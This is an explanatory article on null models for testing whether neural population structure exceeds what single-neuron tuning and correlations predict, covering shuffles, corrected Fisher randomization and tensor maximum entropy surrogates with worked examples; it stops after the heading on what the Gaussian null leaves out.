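# Null models for neural population structure: does it exceed what tuning and correlations predict?

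## Why can population structure be a byproduct of something simpler?

Null models for neural population structure are methods for producing artificial data that share chosen statistics with a brain recording and are otherwise random. Neuroscientists use them to check claims about the joint activity of many neurons. For example, a recording may seem to show that activity in motor cortex rotates through a cycle during a reach, or that neurons in some area form groups with different functions. Such patterns can also result from simpler, undisputed properties of neural activity, such as single neurons responding more to some stimuli than to others, firing rates changing smoothly, and neurons becoming more or less active together. If artificial data with only these properties show the pattern just as strongly, the pattern is not evidence of any further structure.

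The concern that population structure is a byproduct of something simpler has grown as neural recordings have become larger. Two-photon calcium imaging, which films neurons through a fluorescent sensor, can now record hundreds of thousands of neurons at once, according to Stringer and Pachitariu's 2024 review, *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings*. The review also describes earlier studies that suggested activity in many brain areas occupies only a few dimensions. Theorists then showed that this result may have come from the small number of neurons and task conditions in those experiments, and larger recordings from mouse visual cortex revealed high-dimensional activity. In *Structure in neural population recordings*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) stated the problem in general terms and developed controls for it. Researchers who extract features from the internal activity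 of language models now face a similar problem.

### Firing rates as a tensor

In a typical experiment, researchers record *N* neurons while an animal goes through *C* conditions, each a particular stimulus or movement. They repeat each condition many times, average over the repeats and smooth the spikes into a firing rate at each of *T* moments. The result is a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers in which the entry *X*(*n*, *c*, *t*) is the firing rate of neuron *n* in condition *c* at time *t*. Each of the three dimensions is called a mode. Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) analysed several such tensors in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*. One, from a monkey's motor cortex, covered 72 reaches that differed in distance and curvature, with 71 time points over 710 milliseconds, so each neuron contributed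 72 × 71 = 5,112 numbers.

Tuning is the dependence of a neuron's firing rate on a stimulus, an action or some other task variable. A tuning curve plots this dependence. MacLean and Hatsopoulos describe the curve as a single neuron's trial-averaged response, which reflects that the neuron is more likely to spike when a certain feature is present. Some neurons depend on several variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In the simplest form, such a neuron's firing rate is a baseline plus *a* times the stimulus *s* plus *b* times the decision *d*, where *a* and *b* are both nonzero.

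A readout is a weighted sum of the activity of many neurons, with weights chosen so that the sum reflects one variable. Stringer and Pachitariu describe a common readout called the coding direction, which is the average activity of neurons with similar tuning minus the average activity of neurons with the opposite tuning. A readout can isolate one variable even when every neuron mixes several. Suppose that, baselines aside, one neuron fires at 2*s* + *d* and another at *s* + 2*d*, where *s* is the stimulus and *d* is the decision. Twice the first rate minus the second equals 3*s*, which depends only on the stimulus, and twice the second minus the first equals 3*d*, which depends only on the decision. This works for any two neurons whose coefficients are not in the same proportion, so it doesn't require the neurons to be specially organised.

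Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For neurons *i* and *j* it is the average, over all conditions and times, of

(*X*(*i*, *c*, *t*) − *m*ᵢ) × (*X*(*j*, *c*, *t*) − *m*ⱼ),

where *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ are the two neurons' mean rates. A researcher can do the same for a pair of time points, summing over neurons and conditions, or for a pair of conditions, summing over neurons and times. So the tensor has three tables of covariances, one for each mode, and these are its marginal covariances. The table for times records how smooth the activity is, among other things: in smooth data neighbouring moments covary strongly.

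Principal component analysis (PCA) works on one such table. The researcher first flattens the tensor into a matrix with one row per neuron and one column for each combination of condition and time. PCA then finds the readout with the largest variance, given that its squared weights must add up to one. Each later readout has the largest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. A component's importance is usually measured by its share of the total variance. Because PCA is calculated from covariances, strong covariances between neurons will always produce a few large components, whatever caused those covariances.

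### From a pattern to a p-value

The disputed claims are of four main kinds. The first concerns readouts, where a population contains a clean signal for a variable that no single neuron carries cleanly. The second concerns rotations, and the best-known example is the 2012 finding by Churchland and colleagues that activity in motor cortex rotates in a consistent direction during reaching. The third is that neurons form clusters by what they respond to. The fourth concerns spike patterns, the combinations of neurons that fire together within a brief window, where the data are zeros and ones rather than smoothed firing rates.

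To test any of these a researcher first reduces the pattern to a single number, the summary statistic. It might be the share of variance that a readout captures, or the fit of a dynamical model. The researcher then produces many surrogate datasets, artificial data that keep chosen statistics of the recording, and computes the same number for each. The spread of those values is the null distribution. The p-value is, roughly, the fraction of surrogates that score at least as high as the real data, or, in the wording of The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, it comes from the percentile of the real value within the null distribution. The usual formula counts the real dataset as one of the draws:

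*p* = (1 + number of surrogates that score at least as high) / (*S* + 1),

where *S* is the number of surrogates. Fifty surrogates can therefore never give a p-value below 1/51, about 0.02, which is why *CANNs* (2026), the description of a software toolkit for one class of neural network models, recommends so small a run only for screening and visualisation. A small p-value also has limits of a deeper sort, since it counts only against the particular null that produced it.

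The importance of the null is easiest to see in a neighbouring field. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 121 people listening to a story, and used it to reconstruct eight features of the speech. One of the features with the highest correlations between reconstruction and original was the speech's loudness contour, filtered to frequencies between 1 and 1.1 Hz. This narrow band carries almost no information about what the speaker said. The filtered signal is nearly a plain sine wave, so a reconstruction only has to get the timing right to correlate well with it. When the researchers compared each correlation with its own null distribution, some of the conclusions from the raw correlations reversed.

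### What an ordinary shuffle destroys

The most familiar way to make surrogate data is to shuffle the recorded firing rates, reassigning them at random to other times, conditions or neurons. Real data nearly always show more structure than these surrogates, so passing this test is weak evidence that the structure is more than a byproduct of something simpler.

Stella, Bouss and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*, treat destroying a feature of the data as a way to implement a null hypothesis. A full shuffle destroys the neurons' tuning, the smoothness of their rates, the correlations between them and whatever population structure the researcher hoped to find, so its null hypothesis is that the recording has none of these features. We already know this is false, because neurons are tuned. A significant result confirms that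 at least one of the destroyed features was present and affected the statistic, but we can't tell from it which one.

Some published controls destroy the tuning of single neurons along with any population structure. *Neural Population Dynamics Underlying Expected Value Computation* reports that its full shuffle entirely destroyed the way the neurons' rates varied with the task. *Stable Neural Population Dynamics in the Regression Subspace*, a study of monkeys, checked its PCA with three shuffles: one permuted the neurons separately at each moment, one permuted the moments separately for each neuron, and one did both. In an orbitofrontal population, the variance explained fell under both shuffles that permuted neurons. This is decent evidence that the components were more than noise. But permuting the neurons at every moment breaks up both an organised population and a collection of neurons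 that each keep a steady preference over time, so the result can't distinguish between the two.

A more careful control than a full shuffle preserves one feature of the data. *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making*, on the taste cortex of mice, used two such shuffles. One shifted each neuron's spike train by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning, which preserved each neuron's rhythm but changed the correlations between neurons. The other cut each trial into 5-millisecond slices and put them in the same random order for all neurons, which preserved the correlations between neurons but disrupted each neuron's rhythm. A pattern that requires only smooth firing rates and correlated neurons will exceed both controls, because each control lacks one of the two, and a researcher could easily mistake this result for evidence of something new. Li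 (2018), in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, a commentary on Elsayed and Cunningham, concluded more generally that simple resampling could not distinguish correlations across times, neurons and conditions from dynamics beyond those correlations.

Simulating data without a rhythm makes it possible to measure how often a test falsely detects one. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* reports such simulations of behavioural experiments. When trials were independent, the tests gave false alarms at about the intended rate of 5% or less. When the simulated data had irregular structure in time, shuffling in time raised the false alarm rate. The shuffled surrogates had no structure in time, so any such structure in the data could pass for an oscillation.

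### Two neurons and an oscillator

Elsayed and Cunningham made the same point about populations with two simulations, in which they knew exactly what they had put in.

Two neurons tuned to the same stimulus must rise and fall together, so a single weighted sum will capture nearly everything they do. In one example, a readout of such a pair captured 99% of the variance, compared with 61% after an ordinary shuffle. The readout seems highly significant on that comparison, and it could be mistaken for evidence of a population acting as a unit, but the neurons' shared tuning is enough to explain it.

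For an idealised pair of neurons with equal variance and correlation *r*, the best single readout captures a share of (1 + |*r*|)/2 of their variance. A share of 99% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, while uncorrelated neurons give 50%, the minimum for any pair. A shuffled pair usually lands somewhat above that minimum because shuffled data retain some correlation by chance. In this idealised case, comparing 99% with 61% only distinguishes correlated neurons from uncorrelated ones and gives no evidence of further population structure.

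Elsayed and Cunningham then compared the readout with those from surrogate datasets that kept the means and covariances of the data across times, neurons and conditions but were otherwise random. They devised two methods for making these surrogates, corrected Fisher randomization and tensor maximum entropy. About a third of the surrogates did at least as well as the original data (P = 0.34), so the readout was what one would expect from two neurons with that tuning.

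The other simulation did contain population dynamics. The data came from an oscillator, and the claim under test was that the activity follows a linear dynamical system. In the notation of Seely and colleagues such a system obeys

*x*(*c*, *t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*c*, *t*),

where *x*(*c*, *t*) lists the rates of all neurons in condition *c* at time *t*, and *A* is a fixed matrix. The same *A* holds in every condition, so that the present state of the population determines the next one. For an oscillator, *A* turns the state through a constant angle at each step. The summary statistic was *R*², the share of the variance that the best-fitting linear system accounts for.

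| Simulation | Summary statistic | Simulated data | Ordinary shuffle | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons with one stimulus | Variance captured by the readout | 99% | 61% | No significant difference (P = 0.34) |
| Oscillator | *R*² of a linear dynamical system | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

The oscillator gave 0.87 and the ordinary shuffle 0.09, a gap of 0.78. Against the matched control, at 0.65, the gap shrinks to 0.22, so more than 70% of the apparent advantage came from the means and covariances. This happens because surrogates that are as smooth as the original, and whose neurons covary in the same way, also move from one state to the next fairly predictably, which a linear rule can exploit. The shuffle overstated the significance of the finding, but the dynamics were real and the fit still exceeded the matched control.

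Other groups have since run this comparison on recordings. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* fitted a network model to the responses that follow the end of a sound, then to surrogates that kept only the correlations across time, neurons and stimuli. The model fitted the real data significantly better. This supports a stronger claim than a comparison with shuffled data would, because the correlations kept in the surrogates can't by themselves explain the difference in fit.

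### What counts as simpler

All of this assumes that tuning and correlations are more basic than population structure. Elsayed and Cunningham concede that this assumption is subjective, and some neuroscientists hold the opposite view. *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019) describes a trend towards treating populations as the essential unit of computation in the brain. On that view, a neuron's tuning may result from the circuit it belongs to, so a null model that holds tuning fixed would already include the circuit's main effect.

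Li raises this objection for the rotations in motor cortex. If one group of neurons excites a second group while suppressing itself, activity will pass from group to group and the population state will rotate. The same wiring also makes the neurons covary, so surrogates that keep the covariances will rotate to some extent too. In Li's view, rotation is still a hallmark of a dynamical system. Seely and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that dynamics affect these supposedly simple features. They reasoned that tuning to external variables limits the variety of responses across neurons, whereas shared dynamics limit it across conditions. All three of their datasets from visual cortex were simplest across neurons, and all four from motor cortex were simplest across conditions.

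The matched control tests whether the summary statistic holds information that the covariances lack. A rotation could fail this test even in a circuit that really does rotate. I think Li would be right about causes if the control tested them, but it doesn't. The analyst still has to decide which features to hold fixed, and no calculation can settle that choice.

The number of parameters is an uncertain guide to how simple a null model is. In a dispute over spike patterns, Berkes and colleagues compared their recordings with surrogates that kept only each neuron's firing rate, and reported that these missed essential aspects of the real responses. Okun and colleagues replied with surrogates that also kept the distribution of the number of neurons active at the same moment. *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (2013) points out that the number of parameters in this richer surrogate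 grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas in a model of every pairwise correlation it grows with the square. For 100 neurons, that means about 200 parameters rather than about 5,000. But single-neuron firing rates alone don't determine how often a given number of neurons fire together. So if a simple model should contain only single-neuron properties, Okun's surrogate already includes part of what was in dispute, despite its few parameters.

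## How do you make random data that keep the tuning and the correlations?

Elsayed and Cunningham have two methods for making matched surrogates. Corrected Fisher randomization (CFR) shuffles the recorded firing rates, then adjusts the shuffled data to restore the covariances. Tensor maximum entropy (TME) uses only the means and covariances of the recorded rates, and draws new data from the most random distribution that has those means and covariances on average.

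### The features to keep

A recording has three sets of marginal means: the average rate of each neuron, of each condition and of each moment. A single tensor *M* combines them:

*M*(*n*, *c*, *t*) = mean of neuron *n* + mean of condition *c* + mean of time *t* − 2 × overall mean.

Each of the three means already contains the overall mean, so the formula subtracts two of the three copies. Subtracting *M* from the data leaves a centred tensor, *Z* = *X* − *M*, in which every neuron, every condition and every time point averages to zero. For example, if all neurons fire faster at the start of a movement, the shared increase goes into *M* and doesn't count as a correlation between neurons.

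The three marginal covariances come from *Z*:

TimeCov(*s*, *t*) = Σ *Z*(*n*, *c*, *s*) × *Z*(*n*, *c*, *t*), summed over all neurons *n* and conditions *c*

NeuronCov(*i*, *j*) = Σ *Z*(*i*, *c*, *t*) × *Z*(*j*, *c*, *t*), summed over all conditions *c* and times *t*

ConditionCov(*b*, *c*) = Σ *Z*(*n*, *b*, *t*) × *Z*(*n*, *c*, *t*), summed over all neurons *n* and times *t*

These are sums rather than the averages in the usual definition, which changes only the scale. The diagonal of each table has the same total, the sum of the squared entries of *Z*, because each table sorts the same variance differently.

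These tables keep the tuning by recording how much the conditions resemble each other, which constrains the shape of the tuning curves. They don't record which neuron prefers which condition. Suppose that each neuron's rate follows a cosine of the reach direction, peaking at its own preferred direction, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle. The covariance between two reach directions is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. Any surrogate neuron exactly consistent with this table must have a cosine tuning curve, like the real neurons, but its height and preferred direction are random.

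The three tables contain far fewer numbers than the data, so a great many different datasets share the same tables. Suppose a recording has 200 neurons and the 72 reaches and 71 time points of Seely and colleagues' motor cortex dataset. It contains 1,022,400 firing rates. The tables contain 2,556 distinct numbers for time, 20,100 for neurons and 2,628 for conditions. The total is 25,284, or about 2.5% of the number of rates.

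### Corrected Fisher randomization

CFR begins with a shuffle in the tradition of the statistician Ronald Fisher. It randomly reorders the conditions for each neuron separately, keeping the time course of each response intact. Neuron 1's response to the fifth reach may then be paired with neuron 2's response to the fortieth.

This shuffle preserves more than most. Every neuron keeps all its original time courses, so its variance is unchanged. TimeCov is also unchanged, since a sum over conditions doesn't depend on their order. The other two tables change because neurons that rose and fell together no longer do, except by chance, and conditions that evoked similar responses across the population no longer do.

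To repair this, CFR replaces each shuffled neuron by a weighted sum of all the shuffled neurons. The weights form an *N* × *N* matrix *K*, and the surrogate is

*S*(*i*, *c*, *t*) = Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) × *Z*(*j*, π*ⱼ*(*c*), *t*), summed over all neurons *j*,

where π*ⱼ*(*c*) is the condition that the shuffle moved into place *c* for neuron *j*. The same weights apply at every moment and in every condition.

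An example with two neurons shows how mixing restores a correlation. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98 in the original data, and the shuffle reduces the correlation to zero. The first surrogate neuron is 0.774 times the first shuffled neuron plus 0.633 times the second, and the second surrogate neuron has the same weights swapped. Each surrogate neuron then has a variance of 0.774² + 0.633² = 1.00, and their covariance is 2 × 0.774 × 0.633 = 0.98. Other weights also work, because rotating the uncorrelated shuffled neurons before mixing them would restore NeuronCov just as well. This leaves some freedom to choose weights that also suit the other two tables.

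CFR chooses the weights by minimising a single error:

error(*K*) = ‖TimeCov − TimeCov′‖² / ‖TimeCov‖² + ‖NeuronCov − NeuronCov′‖² / ‖NeuronCov‖² + ‖ConditionCov − ConditionCov′‖² / ‖ConditionCov‖².

The dash marks the surrogate's table, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. Dividing by the size of the original table makes the three errors comparable, so that a table with a few very large entries doesn't dominate the fit. The last step is to add *M* back. Each further surrogate needs a new shuffle and newly fitted weights.

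No formula gives the best *K* directly, so a computer has to search for it. Reversing the sign of every weight doesn't change any of the three covariances, so each good solution has an equally good mirror image and the error has more than one minimum. Halfway between a solution and its mirror image, all the weights are zero and the error is 3. The search can stop before it reaches the best fit, so an analyst who uses CFR should check how much error remains in each surrogate.

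### Tensor maximum entropy

TME uses the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that reproduce the chosen statistics. Physicists and neuroscientists had already applied this principle to spike patterns. *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (2018), a review, explains that maximizing entropy makes as few assumptions as possible beyond the chosen statistics. Any other distribution with the same means and covariances would have some further regularity that the null model isn't meant to include.

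For a distribution *P* over whole datasets *S*, the entropy is

−∫ *P*(*S*) log *P*(*S*) d*S*.

TME maximises this under two kinds of constraint. The probabilities must add up to one, and the means and covariances of *S*, averaged over all the datasets that *P* could produce, must equal those of the recording. From here on, *S* stands for a centred dataset, and we add *M* at the end.

The standard tool for such a problem is the Lagrange multiplier, an unknown number that multiplies each constraint and that the analyst solves for afterwards. Setting the derivative with respect to *P*(*S*) to zero gives

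−log *P*(*S*) − 1 − constant − *Q*(*S*) = 0, and so *P*(*S*) is proportional to exp(−*Q*(*S*)),

where *Q*(*S*) is the sum of all the constrained covariances of *S*, each times its multiplier. A covariance is a sum of products of two entries of *S*, so *Q* contains only squares and products of pairs. A distribution of the form exp(−quadratic) is a Gaussian. TME therefore produces Gaussian data because the constraints stop at covariances, without anyone having to assume that firing rates are Gaussian.

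The distribution is much simpler in coordinates built from the eigenvectors of NeuronCov, TimeCov and ConditionCov. Each eigenvector of NeuronCov is a pattern across neurons that PCA finds, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that component. TimeCov and ConditionCov also have eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors are patterns across time and across conditions. Combining time pattern *i*, neuron pattern *j* and condition pattern *k* gives one coordinate of the dataset, *Y*(*i*, *j*, *k*), which measures how strongly that neuron pattern follows that time course with that profile across conditions. There are as many coordinates as firing rates.

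In these coordinates the three target tables are diagonal: they contain the eigenvalues and zeros elsewhere. Flipping the sign of any one pattern leaves the targets as they were. The maximum entropy solution is unique, so it must be unchanged by the flip as well, and this rules out any correlation between different coordinates. All that remains of *Q* is a sum of squares:

*Q* = Σ (*a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *d*ₖ) × *Y*(*i*, *j*, *k*)²,

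with one multiplier *a*ᵢ for each time pattern, one *b*ⱼ for each neuron pattern and one *d*ₖ for each condition pattern. A Gaussian variable *y* with variance *v* has a density proportional to exp(−*y*²/(2*v*)). Matching the two expressions gives the central formula of the method:

*v*(*i*, *j*, *k*) = 1 / (2(*a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *d*ₖ)).

The known eigenvalues determine the multipliers. The sum of *v*(*i*, *j*, *k*) over all *j* and *k* must equal the *i*-th eigenvalue of TimeCov, and the corresponding sums must equal the eigenvalues of NeuronCov and ConditionCov. A pattern with an eigenvalue of zero gets no variance, so the calculation leaves it out. For the imaginary recording of 200 neurons, there are at most 71 + 200 + 72 = 343 multipliers. Unlike the search for *K*, this search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations*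 notes that, for maximum entropy models in general, solving for the constraints is a convex problem and is equivalent to finding the parameters that make the observed data most likely.

### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose that each mode has only two patterns with nonzero eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are 6 and 2 for time, 6 and 2 for neurons, and 4 and 4 for conditions. Each pair must have the same sum, here 8, and TME divides this total among 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 coordinates.

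The two condition patterns have the same eigenvalue, so their variances are the same and we only need to solve for one of them. Its variances sum to 4, with 3 for the first time pattern and 1 for the second, and the same split between the two neuron patterns. Let *x* be the variance of the coordinate that combines the first time pattern with the first neuron pattern. Then the two coordinates that combine a first pattern with a second one each have variance 3 − *x*, and the coordinate that combines the two second patterns has variance 1 − (3 − *x*) = *x* − 2.

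The entropy of independent Gaussian variables rises with the logarithms of their variances, so the task is to make the product *x*(3 − *x*)²(*x* − 2) as large as possible. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

1/*x* − 2/(3 − *x*) + 1/(*x* − 2) = 0,

which simplifies to 2*x*² − 6*x* + 3 = 0. The solutions are 2.366 and 0.634. Only the first makes *x* − 2 positive, so the four variances are 2.366, 0.634, 0.634 and 0.366.

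These values should also fit the general formula, in which 1/(2*v) is a sum of multipliers. For the four variances, 1/(2*v) is 0.2113, 0.7887, 0.7887 and 1.3660. The formula reproduces all four, up to rounding, if the condition multipliers are zero and the time and neuron multipliers are both 0.1057 for the first pattern and 0.6830 for the second.

A quicker way to get four variances with the right sums would be to multiply the shares. The first time pattern and the first neuron pattern each have 6/8 of the total, so their combination would have a variance of 4 × 6/8 × 6/8 = 2.25. Statisticians often use this model, called separable or matrix-normal, for data in tables.

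| Time pattern | Neuron pattern | TME variance | Separable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 2.366 | 2.25 |
| First | Second | 0.634 | 0.75 |
| Second | First | 0.634 | 0.75 |
| Second | Second | 0.366 | 0.25 |
| Product of the four | | 0.348 | 0.316 |

Both columns satisfy the constraints: 2.366 + 0.634 and 2.25 + 0.75 both make 3, and 0.634 + 0.366 and 0.75 + 0.25 both make 1. But the TME product is 10% larger, which adds 0.095 nats of entropy over the two conditions (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The separable answer has lower entropy because the entries are variances, and Gaussian entropy depends on their logarithms. Multiplying the row and column shares would maximise the entropy if the entries were probabilities, as in a contingency table.

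The separable model also makes both neuron patterns split their variance between time patterns 1 and 2 in the ratio 3 to 1, which the constraints do not require. Under TME, the ratio is 3.7 to 1 for the stronger neuron pattern and 1.7 to 1 for the weaker one. If time pattern 1 is slow and time pattern 2 is fast, the weak and strong population patterns are equally smooth in the separable surrogates, but the weak ones are rougher in the TME surrogates. A statistic that depends on the smoothness of the weaker components could therefore give different p-values under the two models, even though their covariances across time, neurons and conditions are the same.

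### Drawing a million numbers without a trillion

The usual way to draw correlated Gaussian numbers starts with a table of the covariance between every pair of them. For the recording of 200 neurons, this table would be about a million by a million and take up around eight terabytes at double precision. TME doesn't need to build the table, because the table's eigenvectors are all the combinations of a time pattern, a neuron pattern and a condition pattern.

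1. Compute the three marginal covariances and find their eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
2. Solve for the multipliers, at most 343 of them, and use the formula to get the variance of each coordinate.
3. Draw an independent standard Gaussian number for each coordinate and multiply it by the square root of that coordinate's variance.
4. Convert the coordinates back into firing rates, one mode at a time: first from time patterns to times, then from neuron patterns to neurons, then from condition patterns to conditions.
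5. Add *M*.

The first two steps run once, and the last three repeat for each new surrogate. Step 4 takes about 351 million multiplications. Multiplying the same numbers by a full table would take about a trillion, roughly 3,000 times as many.

Mathematicians describe this shortcut with the Kronecker product, written ⊗, which builds a large matrix from two small ones by multiplying every entry of the first by the whole of the second. The separable model's covariance is the Kronecker product of three small covariance matrices. In TME it is the inverse of the covariance that has a simple form, and the form is a Kronecker sum:

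inverse covariance = 2(*A* ⊗ *I* ⊗ *I* + *I* ⊗ *B* ⊗ *I* + *I* ⊗ *I* ⊗ *D*),

where *A*, *B* and *D* are the matrices of multipliers for time, neurons and conditions, and each *I* is an identity matrix of the right size. The sum of multipliers in the formula for *v* is this expression in the eigenvector coordinates. The same structure has come up outside neuroscience. *Graphical Modelling without Independence Assumptions for Uncentered Data* (2024), which estimates networks of cells and of genes from the same table, lists the link to a maximum entropy distribution among its reasons for using the Kronecker sum.

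### Three sets of surrogates

An analyst can leave out some of the covariance constraints. Surrogate-T keeps the covariance across time only, surrogate-TN across time and neurons, and surrogate-TNC across time, neurons and conditions. All three keep the marginal means.

With only the time constraint, the formula for the variance reduces to 1/(2*a*ᵢ), so every neuron and condition gets an equal share of each time pattern's variance. In the small case, the four variances become 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The variances of the time patterns still add up to 6 and 2 over both conditions, but those of the neuron patterns are now 4 each, where the data have 6 and 2. A surrogate-T dataset is therefore a collection of unrelated, equally smooth neurons. Adding the neuron constraint brings the four variances back to 2.366, 0.634, 0.634 and 0.366. Adding the condition constraint then changes nothing in this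 example, because the condition eigenvalues were already equal.

Conditions in real data rarely contribute equally, so surrogate-TNC usually differs from surrogate-TN, and comparing all three surrogates can show what produces a result. If surrogate-T datasets score as high as the recording, smoothness is enough to produce the pattern. If surrogate-T scores low but surrogate-TN scores as high as the recording, the pattern also needs neurons that covary. Exceeding surrogate-TNC is usually the hardest of the three tests to pass, and it is the one that fully matches the question. The choice of constraints also matters in maximum entropy models of spiking, where success depends crucially on measuring the right quantities, according to *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025).

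CFR can produce a similar range of surrogates. Without mixing, its shuffle preserves TimeCov and each neuron's variance, so it gives something close to surrogate-T. Leaving the ConditionCov term out of the error gives a counterpart of surrogate-TN.

### How the two methods differ

Each CFR surrogate closely matches the covariances of the recording if the search for *K* went well. TME guarantees the match only on average. In the small case, the variance along the first time pattern should be 6, but it varies between surrogates with a standard deviation of 4.9 because only four random numbers contribute to it. Surrogates for larger datasets can vary much less. If *m* independent coordinates contribute equally to a pattern, the standard deviation is a fraction √(2/*m*) of the expected variance, which is 20% for 50 coordinates and 2% for 5,000. The variation depends on how many coordinates carry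 substantial variance, and that number can be small for a recording dominated by a few components, even if it contains a million firing rates.

This matters most for statistics that the covariances determine directly. The variance of the first principal component is the largest eigenvalue of NeuronCov, so a CFR surrogate with a good fit has almost the same value as the recording. In TME surrogates, the value is on average at least as high as in the recording, because PCA picks the direction with the most variance in each surrogate, including variance that arose by chance. Neither method can or should show that such a statistic is surprisingly large, because the null hypothesis already includes the covariances that determine it.

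However, CFR can keep unintended structure, because its surrogates are weighted sums of real time courses. If every neuron has a sharp burst at a particular moment, or a characteristic sequence of peaks, traces of these shapes will survive the shuffle and the mixing, although means and covariances alone don't imply them. If these shapes raise the summary statistic, they also raise it in the surrogates, which makes the test less likely to detect real structure. CFR also needs enough conditions to shuffle. With two conditions, each neuron has only two possible orders, whereas TME can draw as many different surrogates as the analyst wants.

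TME's surrogates contain nothing beyond the chosen constraints, so they can also miss features of real firing rates. Real rates can't fall below zero and often have long upper tails, while a Gaussian surrogate is symmetrical about its mean and can go negative. A statistic that responds to those tails may therefore be higher in the data than in the TME surrogates even if the population has no interesting dynamics. A finding that exceeds both TME and CFR surrogates is safer than one that exceeds only TME, because the CFR surrogates keep some of the shape of the real responses. A later alternative, the covariance-matched permutation test (CMPT), doesn't use mixing and looks for shuffles that nearly preserve the covariance between neurons.

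### A test on the auditory cortex

*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* used all three types of TME surrogate for comparison. The researchers wanted to know whether OFF responses, the brief firing of many neurons after a sound ends, come from neurons acting on one another. The data covered 2,343 neurons in three awake mice, which heard each of 16 sounds 20 times. The sounds were pure tones or noise, lasted one or two seconds, and grew steadily louder or softer.

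The researchers averaged over the repeats and reduced the population to its first 100 principal components, which explained more than 90% of the variance. The second mode of their tensor therefore indexed components instead of neurons. Their surrogates T, TK and TKC correspond to surrogate-T, -TN and -TNC.

Their network model has no input after the sound ends. Each component decays towards its baseline and also receives a weighted sum of all the components:

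rate of change of *r*ᵢ = −*r*ᵢ + Σ *J*(*i*, *j*) × *r*ⱼ, summed over all *j*.

With 100 components, *J* has 10,000 weights. When fitted to all 16 sounds at once, the model reached an *R*² of 0.52 on held-out stretches of data. This was significantly better than its fit to the surrogates, which had the same smoothness and correlations as the real data.

Surrogates that match the covariances don't show whether single neurons could produce the responses alone. The study tested this with a second model, in which each neuron has one fixed time course after a sound and the sound sets only its size. For one sound at a time, this model did better than the network, with an *R*² of 0.75 against 0.52. For all 16 sounds together, its *R*² fell to 0.1, while the network's stayed at 0.52. Real neurons changed the shape of their response from sound to sound, which a fixed time course can't reproduce. The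 two comparisons make a reasonable case for collective dynamics, but they don't show that the dynamics arise in the auditory cortex. According to the study, the cortex also receives input from the thalamus and other areas with strong OFF responses, and could inherit part of the pattern from them.

An ordinary shuffle was the better tool for another question in the same study. Responses to the same sound vary from one presentation to the next, and this variability grew along the direction in which the average response was largest. The researchers shuffled the order of the presentations separately for each neuron. This suited the question because it removes only the fluctuations that neurons share and leaves each neuron's own variance in place. The growth became much weaker, so most of it must have come from the shared fluctuations.

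Other groups have used TME with quite different summary statistics. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reports how similar the main components of activity in different animals are after the best possible alignment. Alignment can make even unrelated signals look similar, so the study used TME surrogates and randomly chosen stretches of real data to estimate how much similarity to expect without preserved dynamics.

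*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* used TME to test whether principal components that follow the evidence for a decision simply result from the tuning of single cells. The statistic was the strongest correlation between the evidence and any of the top ten components. The researchers also took the strongest of the ten correlations in every surrogate, so that the surrogates and the recording had the same number of chances to produce a match by luck.

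## What does passing or failing such a test show?

A small p-value from a matched test means that random data with the recording's means and covariances would rarely score as high as the recording did. This rules out the explanation that the tuning, smoothness and correlations in the three tables are enough to produce the pattern. It doesn't show that the researcher's explanation is correct, because several mechanisms may produce the same pattern.

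Artificial networks show this clearly because their wiring is known. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained networks to control a simulated arm with six muscles. Each network had two layers of 500 units and received delayed signals about the arm's joints and muscles. In some networks, the researchers removed the recurrent connections, which link units in the same layer, so activity could change over time only because the input changed. They fitted a linear dynamical system that allowed only rotation and compared its *R*² with the values from 1,000 TME surrogates. The *R*² for networks without recurrent connections still exceeded the surrogate values, at 0.43 when the arm resisted a push (p = 0.02) and 0.46 when it reached for a target (p = 0.01).

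The rotations in these networks came from the arm. A joint's velocity changes before its position does, so the joint signals rotate, which makes the units' activity rotate too. It would therefore be wrong to interpret these rotations as neuroscientists often have in motor cortex, as a sign that the network generates its own activity through its internal connections. The test correctly showed that the rotation exceeded what the covariances predict, but it did not show where the rotation came from.

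A p-value doesn't measure the strength of a pattern either. When the simulated arm followed a target moving at constant speed, the *R*² for rotation was only 0.13 but still significant. Surrogates take their covariances from the dataset under test, so a poor fit can be significant if the surrogates fit even worse. Reporting the typical surrogate score next to the real one is therefore more informative. For the intact network resisting a push, the real *R*² was 0.55 and the surrogate median was 0.27.

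Comparing explicit models gives better evidence about mechanisms than rejecting a null model does. Seely and colleagues applied their tensor analysis to recordings and to existing models of motor cortex, and only the dynamical models had the same structure as the recordings. This is evidence against the other models they tested, whereas rejecting a null cannot count against any specific mechanistic model. The comparison still covers only models that had already been built.

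### What the Gaussian null leaves out

TME surrogates differ from real firing rates in at least two ways that may not interest the analyst, and either difference can cause the test to reject the null model.

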